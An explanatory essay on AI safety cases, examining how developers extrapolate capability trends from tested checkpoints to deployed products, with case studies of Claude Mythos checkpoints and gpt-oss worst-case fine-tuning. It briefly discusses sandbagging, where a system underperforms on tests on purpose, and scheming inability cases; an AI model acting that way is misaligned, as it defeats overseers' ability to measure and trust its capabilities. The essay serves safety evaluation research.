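# Trend extrapolation and safety buffers between evaluated and deployed AI models

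## How safety cases argue from tests run before release

Companies that build large general-purpose AI models test each new one for dangerous capabilities before release, such as helping a novice break into computer systems or guiding someone towards a biological weapon. If the model performs poorly on these tests, the company counts that as a reason to release it. But the tests measure one version of the model on one date, and people go on using the product for months afterwards, often in improved versions. To keep relying on the result, the company needs to forecast how much more capable the product will become before the next round of tests. Developers and researchers often make that forecast by extrapolating past progress, and they leave a margin for error called a safety buffer.

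Suppose a company tests a model in March and it fails almost every hard hacking exercise. Engineers train the model further in April, and the company releases it in May. In August the company adds a web browser and a new scaffold, which is software around a model that supplies tools, memory and a loop for working through long tasks. The testers in March examined a saved version of the model, called the evaluated checkpoint. Customers in August use the deployed system, which is the model with its final training, its tools, its prompts and a computing budget that may be larger than any the testers allowed. The March finding may well still be true in August, but the March tests alone cannot establish that because they did not cover the later training and tools.

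### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and rail write them, and by 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed interest in writing them for AI. The definition in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes a time limit. A developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a "deployment window" stays below an acceptable figure (the paper's example is 0.1%), and has to repeat the assessment to extend the window.

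The simplest kind of safety case for an AI system is an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues compare the system to a robber who wants a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it, but only until the infant learns to walk. The other kinds of argument, which are harder to make, are control (safeguards would stop a capable system from doing harm), trustworthiness (a capable system would reliably behave well) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for the system). As late as November 2026, Westover wrote in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the AI Futures Project's blog, that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If he is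 right, a developer has good reason to rely on the inability argument for as long as the test results support it.

To make an inability argument, a developer first needs a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it says stronger safeguards become necessary. To check whether a model has reached that level without letting it do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon, testers use proxy tasks. These are safe exercises chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the dangerous task either. For example, Clymer and colleagues use setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, as a proxy for an AI system earning money and keeping itself running on the internet.

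A model's failure on a proxy task is weak evidence that it lacks a capability if the testers did not try hard. One success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure may only be the result of a poor prompt. So the argument also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do through better prompts, tools, or fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task done well).

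### The cyber template, from top claim to test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a full argument of this kind for one danger, cyberattacks. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It uses Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation that safety engineers use in other industries. Evidence supports the lowest claims, and arguments connect each claim to the narrower ones beneath it. The top claim, that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too broad to establish with any single test. The lowest claims are narrow enough to check with a test score, such as the claim that the system did no better than a junior security professional on a particular set of exercises.

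Goemans and colleagues split cyber risk into novel attacks and conventional ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on the developer to watch for new threats after release, revise the safety case when it finds one, and keep an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. They attach defeaters to this part, which are stated reasons why a claim might fail despite its evidence. Here, harm could arrive faster than the monitoring can catch it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. A developer cannot withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to download, and they suggest the safety case for such models may need more foresight from the start.

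Developers can list conventional attacks as risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks, who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The safety case must rule out uplift, which here means raising this person to the level of the next tier of attacker, an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system too weak to enable the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones.

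Next, the template replaces the risk model with proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and the other covers exploiting them. The exercises are valid proxies only to the extent that they resemble a real attack, so the developer has to defend that resemblance separately. It also has to defend the pass mark, ideally with experiments that show how well people of each skill level do on the same exercises. One defeater at this stage is that evaluators under pressure to release a product may pick tasks that the system happens to be bad at.

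Finally, the developer runs the tests by letting the system work alone, giving it human help, or measuring how much better people do with the system than without it. The scores support the bottom claims only if the testers made no material errors and brought out the system's real ability. According to Goemans and colleagues, scores could be too low because testers put in too little effort (prosaic underelicitation) or because the system underperforms on purpose (sandbagging).

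The template is meant as a proof of concept. It leaves several of its own defeaters without a full answer and treats each claim as simply true or false, though it suggests that later versions attach probabilities. In a commentary on the template, the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* endorses it for systems with low enough capabilities and adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds. This qualification is important after March because a model that scores just below the thresholds in March leaves more doubt about the March result and also needs less improvement before that result stops being true.

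### Where time enters

Almost none of the claims in this chain are dated, yet several hold only for a limited time. The clearest example is the claim about elicitation. For the more sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to use the methods that experts currently consider best, and to keep refining prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains dwindle. Ideally, testers should continue as long as any known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. This standard is demanding, but it covers only approaches known at the time of the test, so testers who fully met it in March would still have missed a scaffold invented in July.

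The paper acknowledges part of this problem. It suggests that evaluators follow public leaderboards to see what enhancements people are applying to similar deployed models, but concedes that some actors have reasons to keep their improvements secret. To account for what evaluators miss, it proposes conservative capability thresholds. If the developer sets the threshold well below the level at which harm becomes likely, "an uptick in performance in the real world" need not turn into a dangerous capability.

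Goemans and colleagues do not say how much lower the conservative threshold should be, or how to work it out. Setting it requires an estimate of how large the uptick could be before somebody tests again, so the threshold depends on a forecast. (Another GovAI paper from the same year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), includes a sketch with a stated buffer.) The template's glossary defines prosaic underelicitation as falling short of what an attacker's elicitation could "reasonably foreseeably" achieve, so a tester also has to forecast how elicitation techniques will develop.

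The template's only evidence about how fast capability itself can change appears in one sentence of its discussion of sandbagging. If a system is hiding its hacking ability, testers can fine-tune it on demonstrations of successful hacking, which should bring the ability out unless the system can somehow defeat the fine-tuning. Defeating it would take abilities far beyond those the testers had seen, so the system would have to have made a sudden and significant jump. The template suggests that monitoring the scaling trend of a model family may offer some evidence against such jumps. The scaling trend is how a model's error in its main training run, or its performance on tasks, changes with the size of the model or the amount of computation used to train it.

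The absence of abrupt jumps in capability is a supporting remark in the discussion of sandbagging, which the paper treats as a hypothetical problem, and a less relevant one in a case that deals strictly with misuse. But applying the March result in May depends on the same premise. A conservative threshold covers only gains of an anticipated size. If further training in April could produce a leap of any size, no margin would be enough, and the developer would have to test again before release whatever the March scores were. The argument therefore depends on the absence of abrupt jumps far more than the placing of the sentence suggests, and "may offer some evidence" is weak support for it. A trend plotted against model size or training computation can inform a judgement about a larger model in the same family, but not about the browser and scaffold added in August, which changed neither quantity.

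Clymer and colleagues state the premise explicitly. Their standard inability argument requires a developer to defend, among other claims, that the system will stay incapable of the proxy tasks even as it learns or as people modify it during the deployment window. They see two ways to defend this claim. The developer can keep testing after release, which helps only if nobody has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since a company cannot withdraw a stolen copy. Or it can forecast, for instance by extrapolating the relationship between training computation and capability, and then show a comfortable margin of safety. To measure the margin, they propose testing easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far the hardest version the system can do is from the real task. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a weak language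 model by 2024 standards. They think it is difficult to rule out that later scaffolds will make current systems dangerous, so they ask for a large margin.

### Early-warning tests as an unwritten safety case

Most developers who rely on inability have not written the argument out. The AI Security Institute holds that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the same observation about AI companies. The article also gives an example of how quickly a test can stop being reassuring. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a test of biology skills, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the part about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, where human experts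 with internet access score about 79%.

Anthropic came closest to writing down the implicit argument. Its safety policy as of 2024 included early-warning tests, intended to go off before a model reached a capability threshold. In a post that year, Anthropic explained that a test not going off "essentially constitutes an argument" that the model lacks the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. An early-warning test therefore measures the current model and, because it is set below the threshold, is also meant to give some assurance for the period until the next test.

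Google DeepMind explicitly relies on the second job. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that has not reached one as acceptable to develop further and to deploy. Each critical level has a lower alert threshold. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that if a model stays under the alert threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular round of testing will stay under the critical level. This claim is stronger than the one in the March example because it also covers successors to the tested model. The company could no longer make this assumption about cyberattacks, because earlier Gemini models had passed the alert threshold in that domain. It therefore did additional testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro and concluded that the model was more capable in that domain than its predecessor but still below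 the critical level.

Google DeepMind has also published a full inability case for scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), using Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case by six outside reviewers, which took about four person-months. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether the case had informed a release decision or was a research exercise. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do the tasks in the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the corresponding abilities in deployment.

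The reviewers were even more critical of how the case handled duration. It applied to "immediate successors" within four months, a limit they found informal because no measurable criterion supported it. They asked for a justified period of validity and a statement of what observed behaviour would end it early. They were concerned partly because the company would be working during those four months to improve its models' creativity and planning, which make a better product but are also abilities a model needs to act stealthily.

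In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an aspiration. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and companies often do it late in a model's development. Under such a rule, the April training in the example would need its own documentation before it went ahead, but the August tools would need it only if they came with more training.

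## The forecast as an argument from trend

In the running example, the company's claim that the August product is still too weak to be dangerous rests on a forecast. The reasoning behind that forecast has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure M has risen along a curve C.
2. The conditions that produced C will hold until the next round of tests.
3. M tracks the dangerous capability.
4. C, projected forward to the next round of tests, stays below the capability threshold.
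5. Therefore the deployed system will stay below the threshold until then.

The step from the March checkpoint to the August product is what Goemans and colleagues call a substitution, an argument that turns a claim about one thing into a claim about a similar thing. Their template makes a substitution between real cyberattacks and practice exercises, which works only if the two are alike. Similarly, the step from March to August works only if the August product resembles the March model in every way that affects how dangerous it is. The four premises are meant to support that resemblance.

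### Objections and replies

Let M be the length of the longest hacking exercise that the company's best model can finish, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In this invented example, M was 1 hour last June, 2 in September, 4 in December and 8 in March, and the company sets its threshold at 40 hours. The curve C doubles every three months, so five months after March it reaches 8 × 2^(5/3), or about 25 hours. That is below the threshold, so the company keeps the product on sale.

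The record of past scores may be wrong, because each score depends on how hard the testers tried. If they brought out only half of every model's ability, M would still double every three months, but every figure would be half the true one. Correcting for this would put the August projection at about 51 hours. The company can address the problem by retesting its older models with its current methods, which corrects the slope, and by putting the most effort into testing the newest model, since the projection starts from its score.

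The premise that conditions will hold looks false, because the company itself plans to change them. If its changes shortened the doubling time from three months to two, M would reach about 45 hours by August. But the company only has to rule out changes that speed progress up, because the product would still stay below the threshold if progress slowed. The company knows its own plans and can test again whenever it makes a change unlike any in the record. But it cannot know what outsiders will build, and their scaffolds may also make the product more capable.

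Scores on practice exercises may also stop tracking the ability to do harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that success on an exercise must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, since otherwise a system could become dangerous by a route that no tester thought of. The best response is to pick exercises that are plainly easier than the dangerous task. They think a developer could perhaps defend this approach when the worry is human criminals, if its testers understand the criminals' methods as well as the criminals do. They do not see how to defend it for an AI system acting on its own, which might cause harm in ways that no human would try.

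Finally, the projection could be too low because four scores only loosely determine a curve. Franklin (2013), in *Arguments Whose Strength Depends on Continuous Variation*, gives the example of a forecaster with fifty years of flood records, who can say much more about a once-in-a-hundred-year flood than about a once-in-a-thousand-year flood. Extrapolations weaken as they move away from the data, though Franklin, a mathematician, finds it unclear how much or why. The company's forecast covers five months, which is long for a record of only nine months.

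The company's best reply is to work out how fast M would have to grow to cross the threshold T. If M starts at m and doubles every d months, it stays below T for t months as long as t < d × log₂(T/m). Here T/m is 5, or about 2.3 doublings, so the forecast for August holds unless the doubling time falls below about 2.2 months. The company then has to defend only the claim that M will not double faster than that, and if it cannot, it should test sooner.

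### What the forecast rests on

*The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, names the parts of everyday arguments. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so, presumably, he is a British subject. Harry's birthplace is the data, and his being a British subject is the claim. The warrant is the general rule that connects them, which is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The backing is whatever supports the warrant, here the nationality statutes. The qualifier, "presumably", marks how strongly the data support the claim. The rebuttal is the set of exceptions, such as Harry's parents both being foreigners.

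In the hacking forecast, the four scores are the data. The warrant is that a measure that has risen along a curve generally stays near it for a while. The company has to back this warrant with an explanation of why scores have been rising and with the results of earlier forecasts, because it has nothing like a statute to cite. The dispute over whether capability grows smoothly is about this backing. The rebuttal would begin "unless somebody changes how the models improve".

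The second premise also looks odd in Toulmin's layout, because claiming that the conditions will hold means denying every possible exception at once. A company would do better to list the exceptions, such as a new training method or a much better scaffold, so that a reviewer could check whether any had happened.

Toulmin's parts fit almost any argument. Douglas Walton, a Canadian scholar of argumentation, instead sorted arguments into types, which he called argumentation schemes. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) gives the general form that many of them share: as a rule, if P then Q; P is true; so, presumably, Q. Each scheme comes with critical questions about where that type of argument tends to fail. One scheme, the argument from sign, covers inferring a coming storm from a falling barometer. Its critical questions are how strongly the sign correlates with the event, and whether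 something else would account for the sign more reliably.

These arguments create presumptions. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), a sympathetic critique, explains that Walton placed presumption between assertion, which the speaker has to prove, and assumption, which nobody has to prove. Someone who accepts a presumption takes on the burden of rebutting it. Godden and Walton (2007) likewise describe a successful scheme as shifting the burden of proof to the objector.

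### A scheme for trends

The standard catalogue of argument types is *Argumentation schemes* (2008), by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. None of its sixty main schemes is an argument from trend, probably because extrapolating from past values is induction, and Walton's earlier book on presumptive reasoning left out inductive arguments because he thought most of them were not presumptive. The catalogue does include an "argument from gradualism", but ICAR's *Collections (4)*, a French research laboratory's guide to such lists, likens it to slippery slopes and to the puzzle of how many grains make a heap.

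A closer relative is the argument from correlation to cause, which in Walton's version infers that one thing causes another because the two go together. The chapter *Correlation and Cause* (2012) calls this scheme reasonable when it meets the right conditions and a fallacy otherwise. *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication* (Demollin, 2021) sets out those conditions at length. Among other things, the arguer must show that the correlation is not due to chance, that no third factor produces both things, and that the cause does not run the other way.

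A trend is a correlation between a measure and the date. Dates do not cause anything, so another factor always drives the trend. Anyone forecasting from the trend has to say what that factor is and whether it will continue.

The following scheme for trends is built from these neighbouring schemes, but neither Walton nor his co-authors proposed it. Its premises are that a measure has followed a curve over some period, that known causes produced the curve, and that those causes will keep working in the same way over a further period that is short compared with the first. Generally, a measure whose causes persist stays near its curve over a short period. So, presumably, this measure will stay near its curve. To conclude anything about danger, the arguer must then add an argument from sign, which treats the measure as a sign of the dangerous capability.

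Eight critical questions go with it:

1. How long is the record, and did testers measure every point in it the same way?
2. What caused the rise?
3. Will those causes persist through the forecast period, and could a new one speed the rise up?
4. Which other curves fit the record about as well, and where does the highest plausible one end?
5. Is the forecast period short compared with the record?
6. Is M still a reliable sign of the dangerous capability at the level the projection reaches?
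7. How did earlier forecasts by the same method, made in advance, turn out?
8. If nobody can answer one of these questions, who has to prove the case, and how strong must the proof be?

The list may be incomplete. The 1998 critique objects that Walton never explains where his critical questions come from or how anyone could tell that a set is complete, and the same objection applies here. Scoring the answers is also risky, because a company could answer seven of the eight questions and score well but still have a poor argument because it had no idea what caused the rise. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the commitments that AI agents make, includes the share of applicable questions answered in its measure of quality, but it also has the evaluator record which questions defeat the argument outright. For a safety case, that record matters far more than the share answered.

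### Russell's chicken and Goodman's curves

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then one day wrings its neck. The chicken's forecast of another meal does well on most of the list, because the record covers the chicken's whole life, the forecast looks only one day ahead, and every earlier forecast came true. A chicken that relied only on this record would have been most confident on the last morning. Only the questions about causes expose the error. The man was fattening the chicken to eat it, so he fed it and killed it for the same reason.

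An AI company is better placed than the chicken because it makes many of the decisions that drive its trend. An outside reviewer who sees the scores but not the training plans is nearly in the chicken's position, and will find the questions about causes hard to answer without disclosure from the company.

Nelson Goodman's riddle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is harder to deal with. Goodman defined "grue" things as those that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims disagree about every emerald not examined by then.

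More than one curve can fit the same scores. The company's scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 fit a curve that doubles every quarter, but they also fit the cubic 1 + x + x(x − 1)/2 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6, where x is the number of quarters since the first test. The doubling curve gives 25 hours for August and the cubic gives 22, so it hardly matters which one the company uses. A year after March, they give 128 and 64 hours, which is a good reason to keep forecasts short-range.

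Keeping the forecast short does not rule out every rival curve, though. One rival adds ¼x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the doubling curve. The added term is zero on all four test dates and never more than a quarter of an hour in either direction between them. By August it adds 19 hours, which brings the total to about 44, over the threshold. With a different multiplier in place of ¼, the curve can reach any August figure and still match the record perfectly.

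Asking which other curves fit exposes this problem but doesn't solve it, because no number of scores can rule out every rival curve. Goodman's answer was that people rightly prefer terms with a long history of use in predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". Constant doubling has such a history in computing, but a safety case needs a better reason than habit. The best available reason is causal. Steady growth in computation might well produce steady doubling, whereas nobody can name a process that would produce the added term. There could still be a curve with a plausible cause that the company has overlooked.

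Franklin's example of continuous variation shows how background knowledge can change what a record means. Every person ever measured supports the claim that all humans are less than 5 metres tall. A credible report of a person 4.99 metres tall would add another supporting instance, yet the claim would almost certainly be false, because height varies continuously and someone slightly taller probably exists. Likewise, a model that scores 39 hours adds a supporting instance to the claim "none of our models has crossed the threshold", so counting the models that stayed below the threshold is no substitute for the curve.

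### Trends in inputs and trends in scores

Because a trend in scores depends on its causes, a company might try to forecast those causes directly by extrapolating inputs, such as the computation used for training, instead of scores.

A company knows much about its future inputs because it has ordered the chips and scheduled the training runs. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could feasibly track these inputs, especially if developers had to report them honestly. They think evaluators would have to follow changes in architecture, data quality, training setups and algorithms as well as total computation. They are much less hopeful about a separate assumption, that evaluators can work out what capabilities those inputs will produce. In the example, a company that plans to triple its training computation still has to predict how many hours that will add to M.

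A forecast from scores avoids this conversion, but the scores combine the effects of all the causes. M might have doubled every three months because of extra computation alone, or because of computation and better tools in equal parts, and the four scores would be the same either way. So when the company adds a browser in August, it can't tell from the scores whether the curve already allows for gains of that kind.

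A company has some reason to use both forecasts. Franklin describes how researchers check carbon-14 dates against tree rings and uranium-thorium dates, and how astronomers check methods for measuring large distances against methods that work only for nearer objects. Agreement where the methods overlap gives some confidence where only one of them works, and extra methods help even if they are unreliable. If both forecasts matched the company's past models, it would have a better case for August than either forecast would give it alone. It would gain little if both depended on the same assumption, such as that nobody will invent a much better scaffold.

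### When a presumption is good enough

Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes*, a later paper with the same title as the catalogue, defend presumptive arguments partly because they let people decide how to proceed when gathering more evidence would take time and money. Planners often face this situation. A company that has to order chips now cannot wait to see next year's demand, and if it extrapolates and gets it wrong, it loses money and revises the plan.

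The same forecast may be too weak for a decision about safety. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right. Clymer and colleagues gave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment window as an example of an acceptable risk. Even ignoring every other source of risk, the company stays within that limit only if a failed forecast leads to catastrophe less than 2% of the time. Catastrophe may well be that rare, since somebody would still have to misuse the product and succeed. But an inability argument contains no evidence about how rare it is, so the company would need a separate argument about safeguards or attackers.

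*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors justify the evidence they require by the severity, distribution, and reversibility of errors and by the feasible alternatives. Here the alternative is to test again before adding the tools, which takes some staff time and causes some delay. The error might be irreversible, for example if someone has already used the product to attack a power grid. By those criteria, the company should rely on the forecast much less for this decision than it would when ordering chips.

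Presumptive arguments are not always weak. According to the 1998 critique, Walton exaggerated how tentative they are. Its example is a doctor prescribing ibuprofen for an arthritic knee. The presumption in favour of taking it is extremely strong if the doctor is an expert who has examined the knee, the prescription matches standard medical judgement and the patient has no condition that rules the drug out. The presumption remains defeasible because new facts could overturn it, but somebody has already checked for the likely ones. An argument from trend could become strong in the same way if the company had good answers to the critical questions.

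The burden of proof is another difficulty. If a successful presumption shifts the burden to the objector, then once the company has pointed to its curve, the critics have to show why the curve will bend. To do that they would need training plans and unpublished test results, which the company has and they usually lack. Walton's rule makes sense in a conversation between equals, but here it puts the burden on the side less able to meet it.

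### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that any regulation based on capability tests should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except where publication would be unsafe (for instance, by alerting criminals to new methods of attack), and to justify those assumptions to outside experts. They think developers who cannot justify their assumptions should still run the tests, but should not use the results to argue that a system is safe. For high-risk systems, they would require development to stop unless those experts judged that the assumptions held with very high probability.

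Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts about future models. Three bear directly on an argument from trend: that inputs are tracked, that forecasts made from them are accurate, and that there is a large enough gap in training computation between a precursor (a weaker ability that serves as a warning) and the dangerous capability itself. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can robustly justify the last one, because no method exists for predicting how large the gap is or whether there is one. If some other factor produces both abilities, they may appear at the same time, and the warning would come too late.

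They accept that a record of accurate forecasts could give evaluators some confidence in new ones, but in 2024 they saw no such record. They also doubted there would be time to build one, since models might become dangerous within a few generations.

Many developers would object that this standard would prevent them from continuing to build high-risk systems. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, and they put no number on "very high probability". The 2026 proposal on validity is more permissive, because under it people can sometimes justify acting before they have narrowed the possible explanations down to one. This would let a company rely on a trend it only partly understood if the stakes were low enough or no better option existed.

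A regulator could require the declaration without adopting the halting rule. In the hacking example, the company would publish its four scores, the methods behind them, what it believes caused the rise and the changes it plans to make before the next tests. It would also explain why it expects the doubling time to stay above 2.2 months. Outside experts could dispute that figure.

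## What can change after a model is tested

If the company in the running example had to declare the changes it plans to make, its list would start with the April training and the August browser. The list would still be incomplete, because other people can change the product too. Five things can differ between the evaluated checkpoint and the deployed system:

- The company trains the model further before release.
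- Somebody fine-tunes it afterwards, perhaps for a narrow purpose.
- Somebody gives it a better scaffold or new tools.
- Users let it spend more computation on each task than the testers allowed.
- An organisation combines it with data or equipment that the testers did not have.

While the company keeps the weights private, it decides who may fine-tune the model. It has much less control over the scaffolds its customers build, and almost none over what they give the model from their own files. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can make any of these changes.

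Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither the main training run nor the standard training that follows it. They name three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation when running the trained model on a task. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, better prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from restricted data, expertise or hardware. The April training is not on their list because it produces a different model.

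Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at GovAI. One of them, Arthur Goemans, was also the first author of the 2024 cyber template. The paper argues that tests before release will protect people less as gains from sources other than the model itself grow. A scaffold costs far less than a frontier training run, and once somebody has worked out how to build one, others can copy it. In one of the paper's examples, the very small open model Qwen3-4B matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers found a better way for it to use extra computation.

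The paper contains no new measurements. It considers the objection that the underlying model may still limit what any scaffold can do, which would explain why many of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans, Altman and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things, even if the best achievable performance stays the same. This reply is about how many people could do harm. The objection matters more for an inability argument about one product, and it would help the company, because if the March weights set a limit, customers cannot add capability beyond it. The company would still need to know how far above the March scores that limit lies.

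### Gains that the testers missed

Suppose the company's March checkpoint can finish 8-hour hacking exercises, and its product can finish 20-hour ones in August. Part of the increase may be due to under-elicitation, meaning that better testing could have revealed it in March. The rest comes from later changes, which the forecast was supposed to predict.

The company could separate the effects of extra training and new tools by keeping the March checkpoint and testing both models with both sets of tools in August. In an invented example, the March checkpoint reaches 8 hours with the March tools and 14 with the August tools, while the August model reaches 10 hours with the March tools and 20 with the August tools. The extra training alone multiplied the result by 1.25, and the new tools alone multiplied it by 1.75. Together they multiplied it by 2.5, more than the 2.2 expected from combining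 the separate effects, so the tools helped the later model more.

These tests would not show whether the gain from the tools reflected under-elicitation, because that depends on whether the tools already existed in March, when the testers could have used them.

A method that existed in March but cost too much to try is harder to classify. Goemans, Altman and colleagues suggest that testers estimate what an actor with given resources could get a model to do over a given period, rather than the most it could ever do. By this standard, testers under-elicit the model if their budget is smaller than a likely attacker's. If computation gets cheaper after March, so that the same attacker can afford ten times as much, that is a later change, even though the model itself is the same.

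### Further training before release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it to selected partners. It is a rare case in which an outside body published results for two checkpoints of one model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). AISI said that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

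The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that partners had the newer checkpoint. AISI's first published results therefore described a different version from the one partners were using.

With only ten attempts per checkpoint, scores of 3 and 6 do not establish that the newer one was better. Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing small numbers of successes and failures, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally capable. In that case, all 167,960 ways of distributing the 9 total successes over the 20 attempts would be equally likely. The two scores differ by at least 3 in 62,120 of them, or about 37% (two-sided p ≈ 0.37). Against a first score of 3, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to bring p below the customary 5%.

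The newer checkpoint also did better on AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. This comparison is also weak on its own, since Fisher's test gives p of about 0.21 for 0 of 10 against 3 of 10.

The best evidence for a real difference comes from a larger collection of tests. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, the version that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead. Some people had compared those two models and concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. The index includes AISI's simulations, so it is not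 fully independent of the two results above.

For a safety case, the company has to show that the released model is no more capable than the one it tested, and the lack of a significant difference in Fisher's test does not establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so the results are compatible with no change and also with a very large one. Showing that two success rates near one half differ by less than ten percentage points would take several hundred attempts with each checkpoint. The company could learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed, as AISI also does, but it would still need many attempts.

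The same question arose at OpenAI in 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI also faced complaints that it tested checkpoints, which are versions still in development, instead of the final models. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called this bad practice, and that OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

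OpenAI's reply may well be right, particularly if little training separates the two versions. But this can vary between releases, and the Mythos results suggest that checkpoints of one model can differ a good deal. A company could support such a reply by publishing both versions' scores on the same tests, with enough attempts to rule out a gap that would matter. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to rerun the most important tests on the final version, which takes time just when the company wants to release the model.

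### Fine-tuning after release

The Financial Times also reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had tested the effects of specialised fine-tuning only on older and less capable models. Four months after Semafor's article, OpenAI published a much more thorough test when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and retrain.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not have built such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible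 in biology, with a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, another of its models, which it had judged to be below "High", the capability threshold in its safety framework. In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on all the others, and the two performed similarly on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. In hacking, the training made little difference. Scores on the hardest exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

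The biology result reflects both under-elicitation and new capability. The released model scored zero on one test because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the human expert baseline on the same test. Testing the released model alone would not have shown the overall improvement, which Wallace and colleagues attribute partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability.

They explain the hacking result by the kind of mistakes the model made. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work through long tasks, so more training on hacking did little to correct them. If that explanation is right, a company could expect modest gains from narrow fine-tuning when a model's weakness is general, and larger gains when the model mostly lacks specialised knowledge or refuses to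 use the knowledge it has.

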